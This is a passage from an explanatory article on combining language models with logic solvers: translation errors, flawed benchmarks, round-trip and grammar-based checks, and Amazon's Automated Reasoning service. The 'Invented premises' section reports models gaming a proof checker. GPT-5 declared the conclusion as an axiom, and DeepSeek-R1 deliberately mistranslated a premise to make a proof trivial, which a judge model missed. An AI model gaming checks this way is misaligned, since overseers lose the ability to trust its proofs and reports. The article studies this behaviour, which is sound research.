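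Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to abstain: a model answers twice and gives no answer if the two disagree. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Without this method, all four models scored below zero when told that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points. They would have done better by never answering, so they were overconfident even when they knew the penalty. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge their own reliability better.

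### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Condition | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A solver's conclusion follows from its premises (soundness) | The solver works correctly | False or contradictory premises; formulas that don't match the text |
| A solver can find a proof whenever one exists (completeness) | Enough time and memory | Questions without a proof, on which the search may never end |
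| A solver always reaches an answer (decidability) | The facts fit a restricted language, and there is enough time | Facts that the language can't express |
| An answer holds in every repair of a contradictory knowledge base | The general facts are right | Which of the conflicting records is true |
| No allowed word substitution changes the output | The bounds are tight enough, or the vote is clear enough | Whether the output is right; other rewordings |
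| The error rate stays below a chosen limit (conformal prediction) | New cases resemble the calibration cases, and the model's settings stay the same | Individual answers; higher error rates on some subjects |
| Average accuracy is at least a stated figure (mechanism-based proof) | A specified set of inputs and a good explanation of the model | Individual answers; so far, whole language models |
| A system makes no false statements because it abstains | It answers only from correct facts and reliable calculations | Every other question |

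## Do logical guarantees survive translation from ordinary language?

Soundness guarantees that a solver's conclusion follows from its formulas, but not that the formulas match the English text and question. In most recent hybrid systems, a language model translates the English into formulas. If a formula means something different from the original sentence, the solver's proof is still valid, but its conclusion may not follow from the text.

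Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, are early examples of the usual pipeline. For the hobby example, it would work like this:

1. A program gives the language model the text, the question and a few worked examples. The model writes a formula for each sentence.
2. The solver reads the formulas. If one has a missing bracket, or uses Caught with two arguments in one place and three in another, the solver returns an error message.
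3. The program sends the message to the model, which rewrites the formulas. Most systems allow only a few rounds of this.
4. Once the formulas run, the solver tries to prove the question's formula and its negation. The answer is "yes" if it proves the formula, "no" if it proves the negation, and "unknown" if it proves neither.

Logic-LM uses error messages in this way. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, has the model translate the problem several times and takes a majority vote over the solver's answers.

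### A valid proof of a false answer

Suppose the text is "Ada and Bea are hobbies. At noon Ada was in Kent and Bea was in Poland. At that moment, every hobby caught a swallow." The question is "Did Ada and Bea catch the same swallow?" The answer is clearly no. But the last sentence of the text has the two readings described earlier, which differ in the scope of "every" and "a":

∀x (Hobby(x) → ∃y (Swallow(y) ∧ Caught(x,y)))
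∃y (Swallow(y) ∧ ∀x (Hobby(x) → Caught(x,y)))

If the model writes the lower formula, which requires a single swallow for all the hobbies, the solver can prove that Ada and Bea caught the same one:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobby(ada) | text |
| 2 | Hobby(bea) | text |
| 3 | Swallow(s) | lower formula, with s as the name of the swallow |
| 4 | Hobby(x) → Caught(x,s) | lower formula |
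| 5 | Caught(ada,s) | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Caught(bea,s) | 2 and 4 |
| 7 | ∃y (Swallow(y) ∧ Caught(ada,y) ∧ Caught(bea,y)) | 3, 5 and 6 |

Every step is correct, but the answer is false. The formulas run without an error message, so nothing prompts the model to correct its mistake. With the upper formula, the solver would find no proof, because Ada and Bea might have caught different swallows. It would answer "unknown" unless the model had also translated the facts about Kent and Poland and added that a swallow can't be in both at once.

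### How errors accumulate

A text usually has several sentences, and one bad formula can be enough to produce a wrong answer. If a model translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that ten translations are all correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a model translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it translates twenty sentences correctly is about 36%. At 99% per sentence, the chance for ten sentences is about 90%. In practice, errors are probably not independent, since a model that mistranslates one sentence with "every" and "a" may well mistranslate the next. Without independence, the chance for ten sentences at 95% could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

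A proof may use only a few of the sentences, and errors in the others don't affect it. But the sentences it uses are not a random sample, because an error can make the proof possible, as in the example of Ada and Bea.

Formulas also have to use compatible symbols. A model might translate "Every hobby caught a swallow" with a single predicate, CaughtASwallow(x), and the question with Caught(x,y). Both translations are reasonable, but the solver can't connect them and will return "unknown". For this reason, the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, October 2026) defines a correct translation relative to a list of symbols, their meanings, and any background facts. Given those meanings and facts, the formula must hold exactly when the text is true.

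This definition divides the work into choosing the symbols and translating with them. The survey concludes that the strongest reasoning models already translate well when given the symbols and their meanings. It finds almost no research on choosing the symbols as a separate task, and no method for measuring how good the choice is.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

A correct final answer doesn't show that the formulas were correct. Suppose a model translates "A hobby caught a swallow" with the birds the wrong way round:

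Catching(e1), Catcher(e1,s), SwallowBird(s), CaughtThing(e1,h), HobbyFalcon(h)

The solver still returns "yes" for "Did a bird catch something?", because a swallow is a bird too. Asking "Did a falcon catch something?" would reveal the mistake. The answer "unknown" is especially easy to get right by accident, since many translation errors prevent a proof.

Researchers still often judge translations by the final answer, because writing reference formulas takes expertise. The ProofFOL collection, for example, consists of GPT-4o translations of problems, kept because they led a prover to the right answer. Some of those formulas may be wrong in the same way as the one above.

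Comparing a model's formula with a reference formula is stricter, but many references are wrong too. Experts wrote the sentences and formulas in FOLIO, a widely used test, and its makers used a prover to confirm that the formulas led to the intended answers. GPT-4 wrote both the sentences and the formulas in MALLS. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), by the same team as the survey, found error rates of 42.5% in FOLIO's validation set and 42% in the part of MALLS's test set that it examined. The prover check did not detect the errors in FOLIO. Correcting the references changed models' scores by up to 23 points.

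Tests of temporal logic have similar faults. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 48.43% of the data in its benchmarks because of ambiguity or inconsistency.

The scoring method can also hide errors. One common score, LE, measures how often two formulas agree as their parts are set to true or false. It ignores quantifiers, so it would treat "Everything flies" and "Something flies" as a perfect match. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving models the symbols in advance and using a solver to test whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

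### Formulas that run but are wrong

Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, measured separately how often a model's formulas run and how often the ones that run give the right answer. Their hardest test was AR-LSAT, 230 multiple-choice questions about logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam. These are the results for GPT-4o with one attempt per question:

| Repair rounds allowed | Formulas run | Right answer when they run | Right answer overall |
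|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

After repair, nearly all the formulas ran, but most still gave the wrong answer. The drop in the last row may be partly due to chance, but the figures give little reason to expect that more repair would make the formulas more faithful to the text. The model only has to produce a formula that the solver can run, and it can do that by changing what the formula means.

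Some systems let the language model answer by itself when the formulas it writes fail to run. With GPT-4, Logic-LM answered 19.6% of the AR-LSAT questions correctly through the solver and 43.0% in total with this fallback. More than half of its correct answers therefore came without a proof, and a user would need to know which ones.

Draft-and-Prune has the model plan in English how to represent the puzzle, then write formulas that follow the plan. It does this 20 times, discards attempts for which the solver finds no possible answer or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest. GPT-4 reached 78.4% this way, compared with 45.1% when the vote included all the attempts. Without discarding, going from 10 attempts to 20 added less than one point, so voting alone did not overcome the faulty translations.

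The discarding step works because an exam question has exactly one right option. Most questions about a text can't be checked this way. For example, both formulas for "Every hobby caught a swallow" are consistent and give a single result for Ada and Bea.

Newer models do far better on these puzzles. GPT-5.2 reached 93.9% with Draft-and-Prune. But Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, scored about the same reasoning in ordinary language (95.7%) as it did with the solver (95.4%). For strong models, then, the main benefit of a solver may be that it produces a list of premises and steps that others can check. That list is much less useful if the premises don't match the text.

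### Invented premises

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could choose formulas that make the proof easier. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this behavior in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. The models wrote their proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step but accepts any premise declared as an axiom. A model could therefore declare the conclusion as an axiom and prove it in one line. Kim and colleagues count an error as gaming, whatever its cause, if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not.

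The models rarely did this when they wrote the formulas and proof together. In some runs, they had to prove an assigned answer, which was often wrong. In others, they also got a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. They usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A language model acting as judge rated the formulas as faithful in 95 of 124 proofs that led to wrong answers.

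The results were different when the models had to settle their formulas first and then write a proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms 107 times in 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This usually happened after a failed proof attempt. A program can detect such changes by comparing the two versions of the formulas. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its formulas, but they already contained its errors, which this comparison can't find.

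In one problem, the text states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it did so at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that connects the place with the event. GPT-5 translated the sentence correctly, couldn't find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence as if it were about the last Olympics, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the proof trivial. Its answer was right, Lean accepted the proof, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

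The finding that gaming is rare therefore depends partly on a judge that misses some cases. The two-step procedure may also have made GPT-5 more likely to invent axioms, because the model couldn't revise its formulas. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Comparing several translations

A solver can't compare a formula with an English sentence, so researchers check translations indirectly. If several models translate the same sentence, a solver can look for a situation in which one formula is true and another is false. For the two readings of "Every hobby caught a swallow", it would find a situation in which two hobbies, Ada and Bea, catch different swallows.

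NeuroSTAR uses such differences between candidate formulas to guide several models towards a single formula. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered test sets. On real driving laws, the main difficulty was a mismatch between the words of the law and the symbols available for the formulas.

Comparing formulas is a stricter check than LINC's vote on answers, since different formulas can give the same answer. But if all the models make the same mistake, they will agree on a wrong formula, which is a serious possibility for models that have learned from much the same text.

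### Translating back into words

In a round-trip check, a model translates the formula back into English and then translates that English into a new formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses this method before it looks for redundant or contradictory requirements. *VeriTrans* (2026) accepts a translation if its round-trip score is above a threshold the user can adjust.

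Translating a formula into English and back can fail to reveal a scope error. A model may turn the lower formula back into "Every hobby caught a swallow" and then translate that sentence into the same wrong formula. The two formulas match because the English sentence doesn't show which reading the first formula expressed.

Concrete examples can reveal the difference. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) uses them to check formulas and reports near-perfect precision on the translations that pass. In the bird example, a program could ask a model whether "Every hobby caught a swallow" is true if Ada caught one swallow and Bea caught another. The model should answer yes, but the lower formula is false in that situation. This check can still miss errors that appear only in situations it doesn't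 test.

### Comparing with a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, November 2026) checks a model's translation of an English sentence into logic using a hand-built grammar and a solver, rather than a language model as the judge. The grammar produces the possible analyses of the sentence, and fixed rules turn each analysis into a formula. The solver then compares the model's formula with these. FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them, and rejects it only after completing the search and ruling out every formula the rules could produce. If the search is incomplete or the rules don't cover the sentence, it does neither.

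Clark and Katz tested several checks on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error.

| Check | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Language model as judge (best of three) | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Round trip (vote of three models) | 0.9% | 98.8% |

On simpler sentences from another test, ProofWriter, the round trip had the opposite problem. It accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the wrong ones. All these judges and translators were models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so current large models would probably do better.

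Clark and Katz also used FOL-Proof as a gate, letting a solver answer a question only if every sentence involved had a certificate. All the answers were right, but the system answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, and 56.7% and 70.2% in two other tests. The chance of a refusal grew with the number of sentences involved, much as the chance of an error does.

FOL-Proof can also help models correct their formulas. When models simply tried again after a rejection, up to three times, they produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases. Giving them a short description of the mistake raised this to 22.8%. Showing them the closest formulas from the grammar raised it to 62.6%, though they could then largely copy the answer.

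However, a certificate shows only that a formula expresses something the sentence can mean. The grammar should produce both readings of "Every hobby caught a swallow", and FOL-Proof would then certify either formula, including the one that leads to the false answer about Ada and Bea. In a test on formulas written by language models, FOL-Proof accepted ten formulas for the long sentences that differed from the references. Five gave "some" and "every" a different scope, which Clark and Katz consider legitimate. The other five were like reading "Some hobby did not catch a swallow" as "No hobby caught a swallow", which few speakers would intend.

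The check doesn't establish which sense of a word is meant either. It matches symbols to words by their form, so the symbol Hobby can pass whether the stored facts are about a bird or a pastime. The rules cover only a limited range of English and need adjusting for each kind of text. Clark and Katz adjusted them with a language model's help and tested the changes on cases from the benchmarks, so the perfect scores may not hold for ordinary documents.

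### How Amazon turns a policy into rules

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks to companies whose chatbots answer questions about their policies, such as an airline's rules on refunds. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. The program first splits the policy document into passages. A language model then picks out the statements that logic can express and writes variables and rules for them. For example, a park's policy that low-season admission costs 75% of the regular fee becomes

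isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

The program sends badly formed rules back to the model for repair. Two passages may use different variables for the same thing, so the program then compares embeddings of the variables and merges those that are close together. It thus relies partly on a distributed representation to determine which symbols mean the same thing, and a mistaken merge could change the meaning of every rule that contains the merged variables.

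People can then review the result, though this step is optional. A solver looks for contradictory rules and generates test cases, and fixed templates turn the rules into structured English for people who don't read logic.

To check a chatbot's answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the program continues only if a solver finds that all three translations support the same claim. The solver then returns "Valid" if the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises, "Invalid" if it contradicts them, and "Satisfiable" if it could be true or false. There are other verdicts for premises that conflict with the policy and for translations that fail.

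In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The solver finds that it is enough, because the park sells $15 of credit for $9, and using it brings the total with tax to about $35.34. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had judged the chatbot's answer correct.

### What "99%" measures

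Amazon has advertised an accuracy of "up to 99%" for the service. The figure above 99% in the paper is for what Bayless and colleagues call soundness. This is a rate measured on test cases instead of the logical property of the same name:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers marked Valid ÷ all answers checked)

A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the counts. The program checked 563 answers three times each, which makes 1,689 decisions:

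| | Marked Valid | Not marked Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The program failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Its soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%, but a program that never marked anything Valid would have a soundness of 100%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining, so they also report the share of correct answers confirmed. They chose the measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone who has just received a "Valid" verdict instead needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong. Of the 179 answers marked Valid, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. This share would be lower for a chatbot whose answers were right more often than those in the test.

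Much of the program's caution comes from requiring three matching translations. With a single translation, it approved 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones. Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. When three language models judged the answers without formal logic and also had to agree, they approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones.

Confirming few answers is less of a problem if the company can send the rest to an employee or have the chatbot revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. The same program judged the answers before and after, so this doesn't show how many of the new approvals were right. Another test used 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. The program approved one revised answer, and three of the language-model judges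 approved all 14.

All the counts in the table come from rules that nobody had reviewed. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the number of correct answers the system confirmed from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced the number of wrong answers it approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. The result is encouraging, but only about a third of the test cases were new to the reviewers. The sample was also small enough that a system that approved 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of the 18 about one time in twenty.

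The review found a familiar translation error. One sentence in the policy denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage allows one for passengers who were denied boarding. The model had written both as strict rules, which is like writing "birds fly" without an exception for ostriches. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding to expect a refund, the program reported that the premises could not all be true. It also returned the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewers what to fix.

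Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. Three models could all produce the same reading, and a solver could prove what follows from it, but only the airline can say which reading it meant.
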